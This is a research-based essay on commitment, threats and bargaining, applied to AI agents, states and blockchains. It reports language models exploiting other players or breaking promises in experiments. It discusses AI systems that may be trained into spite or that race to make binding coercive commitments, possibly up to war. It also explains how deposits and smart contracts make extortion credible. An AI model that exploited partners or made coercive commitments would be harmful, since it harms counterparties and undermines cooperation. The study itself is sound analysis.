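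Commitment can help by making disclosure safe. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers an agent that cannot prove its military strength without also revealing a secret technology. (AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's.) The agent could disclose both on condition that its rival commits not to exploit the secret, and the two could then settle the dispute by a lottery that gives each the same odds of winning as a war. Clifton draws on a result in DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2022) that agents who can disclose and commit conditionally always have an equilibrium available that wastes nothing.

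Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to share. Fearon accepted that such prizes could in principle cause a war but doubted that they often do, because the side that gives way can usually take money or a concession on another issue instead. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts.

Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. War over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, but one in which both sides also suffer losses from fighting. A and B could instead draw lots with a 70% chance for A, which would be worth 70 to A and 30 to B, compared with 60 and 20 from war. But the loser of the draw would get nothing by accepting the result, and could still start a war worth 60 to A or 20 to B. Either loser would fight, so the lottery works only if both sides have bound themselves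 to respect the result.

Powell also doubted that hidden information can explain the longest wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do after a few years of fighting. In the 1930s, Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it learned more about his aims. If ignorance had been the main obstacle to a deal, we would expect Britain to have become more willing as it learned more.

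Distrust explains some of these cases better. Fearon argues in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943 largely because they did not believe any deal with Hitler would be enforceable. But he also sees a difficulty for this kind of explanation, since long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements. If two sides could not make a binding agreement in the fifth year of a war but could in the tenth, something must have changed in between.

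### What commitment cannot fix

Highly capable AI systems might be much better than people at making binding commitments and proving what they know. Clifton suggests that an agent could give its rival a copy of itself to inspect, or that two agents could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But he gives several reasons why such agents might still fight.

An agent whose workings are hard to understand may need a long time to design a more transparent successor, and a rival could gain a decisive lead in the meantime. AI systems may also become able to start a destructive war before they can build such successors or examine one another closely. Some facts may be too complicated to disclose. If an agent's willingness to fight depends on many factors, its rival may be able to learn this willingness only by running resource-intensive simulations of what the agent would do.

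Rivals can still fight when their commitments are perfectly credible, because their demands may be incompatible. If A has committed to accepting no less than 75 and B has committed to accepting no less than 30, they will fight. Rational agents can end up in this position if each has to commit before it knows the other's commitment.

Commitment also doesn't help much if the agents want conflict. A spiteful agent values its rival's losses, which make up for some of its own. Suppose A and B each count a loss of 10 to the other as a gain of 5 to themselves. The bargaining range in the single-prize example then shrinks from 60–80 to about 67–73, so a small misjudgement is more likely to cause a war. If each cares as much about the other's losses as about its own gains, only a split of exactly 70 and 30 will satisfy both. Clifton thinks that training could produce such preferences by accident,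 for example if developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents. An agent can then do well by harming the others, even if it also harms itself somewhat.

Clifton is also unsure whether making commitments somewhat more credible would reduce the losses from conflict. Perfect commitment and disclosure might eliminate wars caused by distrust and hidden information, but a partial improvement could encourage agents to make more threats and leave everyone worse off.

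### Experiments with contracts between AI agents

If Fearon's account is right, agents that can sign binding contracts should waste less than those that cannot. Early experiments used reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, for example, fixed the form of the contract and let the agents bargain only over a number in it. Language models, by contrast, can write the terms themselves.

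*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six language models. The models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a public good, and the researchers told each model to maximise its own points. In the contract condition, each model proposed payments that would depend on how the players acted. The models voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if the players accepted it.

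A simple contract can remove the dilemma in the border war described earlier. Suppose both sides agree that a lone attacker must pay its victim 3. If the other side holds fire, attacking is then worth 2 instead of 5, less than the 3 from holding fire. If the other side attacks, holding fire is worth 3 instead of 0, more than the 1 from attacking back. Each side therefore does better by holding fire, whatever the other does.

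Tewolde and colleagues also tested mediators, which are third parties that announce in advance how they will play for players who delegate their moves to them. A mediator might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. In the remaining conditions, the models either played repeatedly with the same partner or met new partners whose past moves they could see. In the table, 0% is the score when everyone defects and 100% is the score when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common.

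| Condition | Average score | Score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 23% | not measured |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all support full cooperation in these games, so the large differences in their results come from how the models used them. Binding arrangements worked best in a mixed population. Repeated play did almost as well once weaker models had disappeared from the population, and it needs no enforcement. Reputation worked badly, partly because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

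The average for contracts combines very unequal results. A version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 45%. No outcome in these games has a higher total payoff than full cooperation, so some of Gemini's score must have come at the expense of other players.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied promises that fall due later. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, and each must spend a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player that doesn't gets nothing. The players can promise to spend chips on each other's moves, but these promises aren't binding without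 a contract. Six models each played against copies of themselves on 80 boards.

Across the six models, players failed to keep 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 failed to keep 1% of its promises, while the small Qwen-3-30B failed to keep 94%. In one version of the game, the players could first negotiate a contract on who would pay for which squares. Another model turned their agreement into a structured list, and once both players had accepted it, the software transferred the chips automatically. A player that could not pay lost all its points. These contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

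Contracts in ordinary language did much worse. In this version, the judge model reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move. Wyse and colleagues found that on boards where neither player could reach the goal alone, both reached it 61% of the time with no contract, 79% with a contract in code and only 46% with one in ordinary language. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and on average neither covered enough, so the players still had to trade. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer trades, and when they refused one, they nearly always cited the contract. The vague agreement seems to have made them wrongly confident that they had already arranged everything they needed.

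On boards where only one player needed help, contracts written in code raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The researchers suggest that the stronger player may have failed to see how to use its advantage because it had to work out the contract and a new route at the same time, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that contracts protect weaker players. Another type of contract, which is easier to reason about, let players promise each other a share of their points. On 39% of the same boards, these contracts gave points to only one of the players, and enforcement makes such one-sided contracts as reliable as fair ones. When the stronger player made take-it-or-leave-it offers, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

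Both experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier and software that enforced contracts at no cost. Stronger models might find more of the deals that benefit both sides, but they might also be better at exploiting a weak partner. Outside the laboratory, the harder problem is often finding anyone who can enforce the contract.

### How a powerful state might commit to restraint

That problem is most serious between states. Suppose the United States seems likely to develop AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, well before any other country does. Its rivals might fear that this would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. Like A in the two-year example, they would then have a reason to attack while they still could.

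In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly commit not to use an advantage from AI to threaten other nations' survival. They are not convinced that AI could provide such an advantage. But another nation might attack merely because it believed AI would, and the United States would benefit from preventing a war even if it expected to win.

They identify two main difficulties. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty large enough to deter the United States today may be trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. In the two-year example, a deposit of just over 20 kept B honest because B stood to gain only 20 by breaking its promise. A state that could dominate the world would have far more to gain. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. Even if rivals trust the current government, they cannot know who will govern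 later or what those people will want once they have so much power.

These difficulties weaken most of the usual ways to make a promise credible. Staking a government's reputation on a public promise may not work, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a dominant state may no longer care what other governments think. Making a large sacrifice in advance does not help either, because an aggressive government would make it as readily as a peaceful one. The aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is strong enough to dominate.

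Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its word. One option is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American users could run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. This avoids setting a date for returning the assets, after which the commitment would lapse. But it is hard to find an amount that would deter an aggressive government and that a peaceful one would agree to hand over. A state with overwhelming power might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to attack the host at the same time as its victim.

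A more ambitious approach is to make the forbidden action impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or refuse to use them against other countries, and could design weapons that fire only in response to an attack. But developers still cannot make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed, which could require tracking computing power across the country. The limits would have to cover any technology or later AI system that the AI helped to create. If they did persist through every later generation, people might be unable to correct a mistake in them.

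Some steps are possible sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could tighten its control over first strikes and covert action. Patell and Guest think none of these steps would be enough alone, but several together might be. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or expect to catch up within a few years. The United States would then only have to make attacking look worse to them than waiting, which requires much less than complete reassurance.

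The ability to make such commitments could also expose the United States to pressure. A rival gains little by demanding a promise that it cannot trust. If the United States could verifiably limit its AI systems or place its chips under foreign control, a rival could threaten war unless it did so. Even a rival with no intention of attacking could claim to fear for its survival to win the same concessions.

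## How commitment makes threats work

A threatener has to carry out a threat only if the target refuses, and by then harming the target usually leaves the threatener worse off. Schelling used this to distinguish threats from warnings. People who make a threat say they will do something they would rather not do if the time came, while people who give a warning describe what they would want to do anyway. In his example, telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, but telling them that you will call the police is a warning, because you would have every reason to call.

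Evidence is enough to make a warning believable, but a threat also needs a commitment. Suppose the landowner wires a gun to the gate and puts up a sign about it. The sign looks like a warning because it describes what will happen regardless of what the owner later wants. Schelling divided such cases into a commitment, which changes what will happen, and a later announcement, which is in effect a warning.

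Like a threat, a promise commits its maker to something it may later regret doing. But the recipient wants the promise kept, and can either hold the maker to it or release the maker from it. Schelling pointed out that the legal right to be sued allows companies to borrow money, because lenders can enforce repayment. The target of a threat would release the threatener at once, so the threatener has to bind itself through a third party, a machine or its own reputation.

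### Deterrence, punishment, strikes and boycotts

Many familiar kinds of pressure mix threats with warnings. In *Coercive Cooperation*, the engineer Eric Drexler treats a nuclear power's statement that it will defend its homeland against attack as a warning, because the country would want to do so anyway. He treats a statement that it will answer an attack on an ally with a nuclear strike as a threat, because the strike might lead to the country's own destruction.

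Legal punishment is harder to classify as a threat or a warning. Imprisoning a burglar costs the state money and doesn't undo the burglary. In a single case, the state may do better to let the burglar go, so it needs laws that oblige officials to carry out the punishment it announced. But a state deals with thousands of burglars, and sparing one encourages others. This gives it a reason to punish each of them, which makes its announcement more like a warning.

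Nurses who say they will leave for better-paid jobs are giving their hospital a warning. If they say they will strike, but would lose more pay by striking than they could hope to gain, they are making a threat. Their union might make the threat credible by staking its reputation on carrying it out. Schelling remarked that a successful strike may be one that never takes place.

Some shoppers join a boycott because they no longer want a product once they learn how the company makes it, while others would still like to buy it but stay away to force a change. The company may not know how many belong to each group, so it may not know how many would come back if it waited without changing anything.

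Whether something is a threat does not settle whether it is wrong. For example, an invader who announces that he will burn a village because he enjoys it is giving a warning rather than making a threat, but burning the village is still wrong.

### Why the baseline matters

Whether a proposal threatens harm depends on the baseline, the situation we compare it with. For example, it seems odd to say that shoppers harm a company by spending their money elsewhere, since they never owed it their business.

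Threats and offers have the same logical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* observes that "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, which is what would normally happen, and an offer if it isn't. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their wallets normally stay unharmed. The company is making an offer because people who don't pay for a drug normally don't receive it.

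This works as long as we agree on what is normal. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay started the modern debate, imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day, then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave clearly prefers the moral one.

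Some of Nozick's critics wanted the recipient's preferences to decide in every case whether a proposal is a threat. That would count too many proposals as threats, including an employer's proposal to dismiss workers who don't work, since the workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing. Alan Wertheimer instead argued that a proposal coerces someone only if it would leave them worse off than they ought to be and gives them no reasonable choice except to comply. This implies that a police officer who justifiably says "drop the gun or I will shoot" does not coerce the gunman, yet Kiener notes in *Coercion* that the officer seems to coerce him just as a robber coerces a victim. Those who want to count both as coercion define it without reference to right and wrong, and ask separately whether it is justified.

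The choice of baseline also matters for software that negotiates. In a ransomware attack, malicious software encrypts a victim's files and the attackers demand money for the key. If the baseline is the moment the victim reads the demand, when the files are already unusable, the attackers are offering to restore them. They are extorting money if the baseline is the victim's situation before the attack. A developer who wants an agent to make offers but never threats, or to accept offers but resist threats, has to choose which baseline it uses.

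### A threat game

Suppose a threatener demands 40 from a target. Carrying out the threat would cost the target 100 and the threatener 10.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The target pays | 40 | −40 |
| The target refuses and the threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −10 | −100 |

If the target refuses, the threatener loses 10 by carrying out the threat and nothing by walking away, so it walks away. The target can work this out in advance, so it refuses, even though the threatener could do great harm.

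Now suppose the threatener leaves a deposit with a neutral bank and will lose the money if it fails to punish a refusal. If the deposit is more than 10, the threatener does better to carry out the threat. The target must then choose between losing 40 and losing 100, so it pays, and the threatener gets its deposit back. The same kind of deposit, with a different condition for losing it, made a ceasefire credible in the border war.

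The target may doubt that the commitment is real. If it believes the threat with probability q, its expected loss from refusing is 100q, so it pays when q is greater than 0.4. At 0.3, the expected loss is only 30, and the target takes the risk. A threatener can make up for doubt by threatening something worse. If the harm were 1,000, the target would pay even if it thought the threat had only a 5% chance of being real. But Schelling saw that a threat may be so extreme that nobody believes it.

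A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. If carrying it out cost the threatener 200, the target would still pay to avoid losing 100, as long as it believed the threat. The threatener would only need a larger deposit to make the threat credible. Schelling's example is a driver who threatens to smash someone's old car with their own new one.

### How targets can use commitment

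Commitment can also defeat a threat. Schelling thought that a target's best defence was to do what the threat would forbid before anyone could make the threat or, failing that, to commit itself to doing it. He gave the example of police officers who write a car's licence number on a numbered ticket before they speak to the driver. They cannot erase the number, so the driver gains nothing by threatening them. A secret ballot similarly protects voters from threats, and stops them from selling their votes, because they cannot prove how they voted.

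A target that visibly commits to refusing is safe from a threatener that has not yet committed, because the threatener would lose 10 and gain nothing by making a binding threat. If the threatener commits first, the target's best choice is to pay. If both commit before either sees what the other has done, their demands are incompatible, so the threatener carries out the threat and both lose.

Now suppose that a share r of targets have committed to refusing, and the threatener cannot tell which ones. It gains 40 from each of the others and loses 10 on each refuser, so its average gain is 40(1 − r) − 10r, or 40 − 50r. Making a binding threat therefore benefits it on average as long as r is below 0.8.

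| Share committed to refusing | Threatener's average gain from a threat | Targets' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 15 | 70 |
| 70% | 5 | 82 |
| 90% | −5, so it makes no threats | 0 |

Hidden refusal therefore makes targets as a group worse off until it becomes common enough to end the threats. When 70% of targets refuse, the threatener gains only 5 per target, while the targets lose an average of 82. Each target would also prefer that others refuse, because a refuser who receives a threat loses 100 but would have lost only 40 by giving in. Targets that can prove their commitment avoid this problem, although the threatener may then single out those that can't.

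The threshold depends on how much the threatener loses by carrying out a threat. If that loss fell from 10 to 1, more than 97% of targets would have to refuse before making threats stopped benefiting the threatener. Software that lets threateners carry out threats at little loss to themselves would weaken this defence.

### Why coercion also needs promises

A threatener has to commit credibly both to harming the target if it refuses and to not harming it if it pays. A target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to pay. Suppose the threatener demands 40 and is certain to punish a refusal with a loss of 100, but also inflicts that loss on 70% of those who pay. Paying 40 then reduces the target's expected loss from harm by only 30, from 100 to 70, so the target refuses.

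Schelling described a game in which a threat fails without a promise. Row and Column each have two moves, and Column goes first. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column resists | Column complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is lenient** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Row is harsh** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

(The names of the moves are not Schelling's.) If neither side can commit, Row will be lenient if Column resists, because it then gets 2 instead of 1, and harsh if Column complies, because it then gets 5 instead of 4. Column therefore resists and gets 5. If Row commits only to being harsh when Column resists, Column still resists, because it gets 1 by resisting and would get 0 by complying. Row also has to promise to be lenient if Column complies. Column then complies and gets 4, and Row gets 4 instead of 2. Similarly, a government that wants spies to turn themselves in has to promise them immunity as well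 as threaten to hunt them down.

A deterrent threat also implies a promise not to attack if the other side holds back. A country that expects a nuclear attack whatever it does may decide to strike first. Schelling therefore worried that a country too capable of disarming its enemy by surprise could provoke the attack it was trying to prevent.

In ransomware, the promise to unlock the files is often harder to make credible than the threat to leave them locked. The attackers have already locked the files and lose nothing by leaving them that way, so the victim has little reason to doubt the threat. But once paid, the attackers might not send a working key. Suppose the files are worth 100, the ransom is 40, and a victim who refuses to pay loses the files. Paying makes sense only if the chance of getting them back is above 40%. If victims thought the chance was 30%, the attackers could not charge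 more than 30.

Ransomware attackers can decrypt one file as a sample, but this proves only that they have the key, not that they will hand it over once paid. A reputation for returning files is more useful to them, as would be a smart contract that held the ransom until the victim had a working key. A persistent identity would help honest AI agents build a record, but it would also help an extortionist show that past victims got their files back.

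A kidnapper's prisoner may also be unable to make a credible promise. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to let a prisoner go but fears that he will talk to the police. Both would benefit if the prisoner could bind himself to silence. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked.

### Automated nuclear retaliation

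The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to ensure that it could retaliate even if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. The system entered service in 1985. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its communications link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on how automatic the system was, but recent ones mostly agree that a person made the final decision.

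A system like Perimeter can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviets did not tell the United States, so their commitment, like the general's secret mines, had no credibility. In an interview carried by the Californian public broadcaster KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson contrasted this with the American practice of keeping aircraft in the sky 24 hours a day. The Americans told the Soviets about the aircraft because they wanted to deter an attack.

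Perimeter may still have made war less likely. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, said that it protected Soviet leaders from hasty decisions. A leader who received an uncertain report of incoming missiles could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the report was true. On this account, the system helped more by reassuring Soviet leaders than by deterring their enemies. It is no longer secret, and in 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it in a public quarrel with Donald Trump.

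Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In another, he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon but kept control of the decision. In the third, he announced that an AI system would launch the weapon automatically if it detected a NATO missile launch or aircraft deployment. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO defied the warning, and said whether they would support defying it.

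The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the public. All of them read the vague version, and then about half read each of the other two. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. It left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because that sentence might have exaggerated the effect. The third, in October 2024, showed all three versions to 117 members of Parliament.

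| Participants | Estimated chance of nuclear use: automated threat compared with human-controlled threat | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower |
| Public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference |
| Members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% and 38.5%) | About 9 percentage points lower |

Making the threat explicit had a clearer effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 35% of participants given the vague threat thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% of those given an explicit one. Support for using missiles and strike aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. But explicit threats made participants more willing to increase military spending, which would disadvantage Russia in the long run.

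The results from the politicians are the most relevant to a real crisis and the hardest to interpret. The politicians did not think the automated threat was more likely to end in a nuclear strike, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The sample was small, so the finding needs to be replicated.

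All three experiments also assumed away much of the difficulty of making such a threat. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. A real government would have an incentive to announce such a system but secretly keep a way to turn it off, and its enemies would know this.

Mistakes are another danger, as with the missile defence system in Iraq. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. In the first experiment, participants thought accidental nuclear use was over 13 percentage points more likely with automation. This fear could make them more willing to give in, so a reckless government might see the risk of an accident as an advantage.

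### Smart contracts and the first mover

Smart contracts avoid some of the problems a government would have with a doomsday machine, because the other side can read the code and nobody can secretly switch it off. This makes them useful for extortion as well as for fair deals.

Suppose Ann and Bob can earn 100 together if both approve a deal by midnight. Ann uses the same trick as Schelling's house buyer. She locks 100 of her own money in a smart contract that gives it to a stranger if she approves any deal that pays her less than 90. Bob can then have 10 or nothing, so he takes the 10. Bob can check Ann's commitment by reading the code, whereas the owner of the house had to trust the buyer's friend to enforce the bet.

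In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first and the other responds. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to making that player the leader. It also covers the case in which both players have contracts, where the first player can make the terms of their contract depend on the contract the second player chooses.

This weakens the defence of committing to refuse. Ann could write a contract that blocks every deal if Bob deploys a contract to hold out for more. Bob would then get nothing by committing, so he is better off accepting 10. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) attributes the power of such attacks to this kind of conditioning, and shows that in a simple model game, contracts can create an equilibrium that would not otherwise exist. Bob could still protect himself by getting his contract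 onto the ledger first, but Ann has the same reason to get hers there before his.

Researchers call this use of contracts to shift a game's outcome a Stackelberg attack. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) considers how such attacks affect the systems that set blockchain transaction fees. It adds that understanding these attacks may help predict how advanced AI systems will behave, because any system with internet access also has access to a blockchain.

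Another attack resembles a strike. Some blockchain exchanges let people trade against a shared pool of money, which investors supply in return for fees. Those who govern the exchange may decide to keep part of the fees. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024) describes how the investors could resist by using a smart contract to commit to moving to a rival copy of the exchange. Whether this is extortion or fair bargaining depends on who has a right to the fees, so it raises the same baseline problem as a boycott.

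These attacks are mostly theoretical so far. The extraction observed on blockchains usually comes from control over the order of transactions. For example, if someone with this control sees that a customer is about to buy a token, they can buy it first and sell it after the customer's purchase has pushed up the price. The profit available from choosing and ordering transactions is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. Taking it requires no threat, because the customer may not know about it until afterwards.

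Sun and colleagues nevertheless see MEV as a warning for cooperative AI, since it arose in systems meant to help strangers coordinate. But the large sums they cite reflect the incentives in these systems, not how much anyone has extracted through binding threats. MEV shows that people will exploit weaknesses in a commitment device when enough money is at stake, but it is much weaker evidence that they will use the device to coerce others.

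### When coercion is legitimate

The threat game can also describe self-defence. Suppose an aggressor could gain 40 by seizing its neighbour's land, and retaliation would reduce the aggressor's payoff by 100 and the neighbour's by 10. If the neighbour cannot commit to retaliating, the aggressor takes the land. If it can, and the aggressor thinks the probability of retaliation is above 0.4, the aggressor does not attack. An agent that could never make a credible threat could not extort money, but it also could not deter this attack.

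Contracts depend on coercion as well. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that it is irrational to perform your side of an agreement first if nothing compels the other party to follow. A state with the power to punish removes the fear that they won't. Immanuel Kant defended legal coercion more generally, arguing that theft and violence hinder other people's freedom, so coercion that prevents them protects that freedom.

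Schelling quotes an account of the Bhats and Charans, revered bards in western India, who both escorted treasure through dangerous country and guaranteed agreements between chiefs. If robbers approached or a chief broke his word, the bards threatened to injure or kill themselves. Few people wanted to be responsible for such a death, and the threat was credible because the bards were willing to carry it out.

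Drexler also argues that pressure can help bring about cooperation. He imagines two great powers in an AI arms race. Each would gain 95 if both chose to rely on defence. If one came to dominate the other, the winner would gain 100 and the loser would lose 100, so winning is barely better than cooperating and losing is far worse. But a government may not realise that mutual defence is possible, or may be too distrustful to try it. Drexler thinks a rival could press it to cooperate, preferably by warning it about the dangers of the race rather than threatening punishment.

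This depends on the rival being right about what is good for the other side. John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce people to protect others but not for their own good, and a state might reasonably object to foreign pressure on the same grounds. A government that wants concessions can also claim that they benefit everyone, much as an aggressor can claim that its demands are defensive.

Thomas Aquinas thought that only the whole people or a public authority should have full coercive power. John Locke thought a state needs such power to protect its citizens, but he feared its rulers more than Hobbes did. A ruler who can organise force on a large scale can oppress people far more effectively than their neighbours can.

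## When both sides commit to incompatible demands

Binding demands can prevent a deal even when neither side wants to harm the other. Suppose two agents can split 100 between them, and each locks in a demand of 60 or 40 without seeing the other's demand. Each agent gets what it demanded if the demands add up to 100 or less; otherwise, both get nothing. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column demands 40 | Column demands 60 |
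|---|---|---|
| **Row demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **Row demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

As in Chicken, there are two equilibria in which one agent is bold and demands 60 while the other is cautious and demands 40, but the agents have no basis for deciding which of them should get the 60.

In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random. If Column demands 60 with probability p, Row gets 40 for certain by demanding 40, and 60(1 − p) on average by demanding 60. These are equal when p is 1/3. Each agent then demands 60 one time in three, so bargaining fails one time in nine. The agents average 40 each, or 80 of the 100 available. Of the 20 lost, about 11 is lost because both sometimes demand 60, and about 9 because both sometimes demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed.

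Bargaining fails more often when the demands are greedier. In the same kind of equilibrium, it fails 44% of the time when each side chooses between demanding 75 and demanding 25, and 79% of the time when the choice is between 90 and 10.

*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two agents dividing 100. Each can stay flexible or, at a small cost, lock in a demand for any share from half to the whole. A flexible agent accepts whatever a committed one leaves, and two flexible agents fall back on a known split, such as 50 each. In a single round, no agent would lock in a demand below 100. Instead of demanding 70, for example, an agent could demand 100 with a probability of 70% and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible opponent this averages 85, while demanding 70 gets 70. Against an opponent that has locked in 60 it averages 12, while demanding 70 gets nothing.

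Making commitment easier makes the outcome worse. If locking in a demand reduces an agent's payoff by 10, and both agents behave alike, each demands everything 80% of the time and they clash 64% of the time. If it reduces the payoff by 1, they clash 96% of the time and average a payoff of only 1 each. Software may make it very easy for agents to commit.

The prospects are better when the agents bargain repeatedly and each split becomes the fallback for the next round. An agent that accepts a bad deal then starts the next round with a worse fallback. Pei proves that if both agents are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every round. But this does not help in a dispute that two agents will settle only once.

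*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when more than two parties bargain and all of them have to agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes part of the gains. If a majority is enough, no equilibrium wastes any, presumably because the others can leave out anyone who demands too much, though those left out may still do badly.

### The delay between locking in and being seen

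If agents could see every commitment the moment it became binding, the second agent to move would see a demand of 60 and settle for 40. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. A buyer who says them after offering $16,000 for a house gets it at that price, unless the seller has already said them after asking for $19,000.

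Schelling then supposed that the two have to bargain by letter. A letter binds its writer once signed, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. Both may therefore commit to incompatible demands before either letter arrives, and then no sale can take place. A party known to be unreachable has an advantage, because no message can stop it from committing and the other party has to hold back to avoid a deadlock.

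The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a modern version in a 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out about the other's.

Suppose each agent picks a random moment within an hour to commit to demanding 60, unless it has already verified the other's commitment, and verification takes six minutes. They will clash 19% of the time. Cutting verification to one minute lowers this to about 3%. But agents that know the first mover wins will try to commit early instead of picking a moment at random. If verification takes six minutes and both commit within the first six, they are certain to clash.

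### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this pressure to be early could lead powerful AI systems to make disastrous commitments. He considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. Such agents threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They also give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect, so each benefits from committing first.

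Early commitment helps only if others can find out about it, by observing or predicting it. An AI system that can simulate a rival may be able to predict the rival's commitment before the rival makes it. "First" therefore refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in which they act. If one agent locks in a demand on Monday and its rival, unaware of it, locks in another on Friday, Monday's demand did not influence Friday's.

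Thinking for longer also carries a risk, because the agent may learn of a commitment that it then has to accommodate. Suppose an agent can lock in a demand of 60 immediately. It sees a 10% chance that the other side has an alternative offer worth 45 and would therefore refuse the remaining 40, so the deal would fail. Locking in now is worth 54 on average. If the agent checked first, it could demand 60 when that was safe and settle for 50 when it wasn't, for an average of 59. But if the other side locks in 60 during the check, the agent gets only 40. If the agent thinks the chance of this is above about 26%, it does better on average to commit without checking.

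Kokotajlo concludes that agents may commit before they understand their situation. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others.

Even agents that want only to protect themselves could get caught in such a race. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. When they meet many years later, they discover that they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

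Bargaining solutions can differ a great deal. Suppose A can use all 100 units of a resource, while B can use no more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, together they demand about 117 of the 100 units, and each regards the other as the bully. Kokotajlo imagines that such a disagreement could end in all-out war, though he does not consider this the default outcome and describes his claims as "weakly held".

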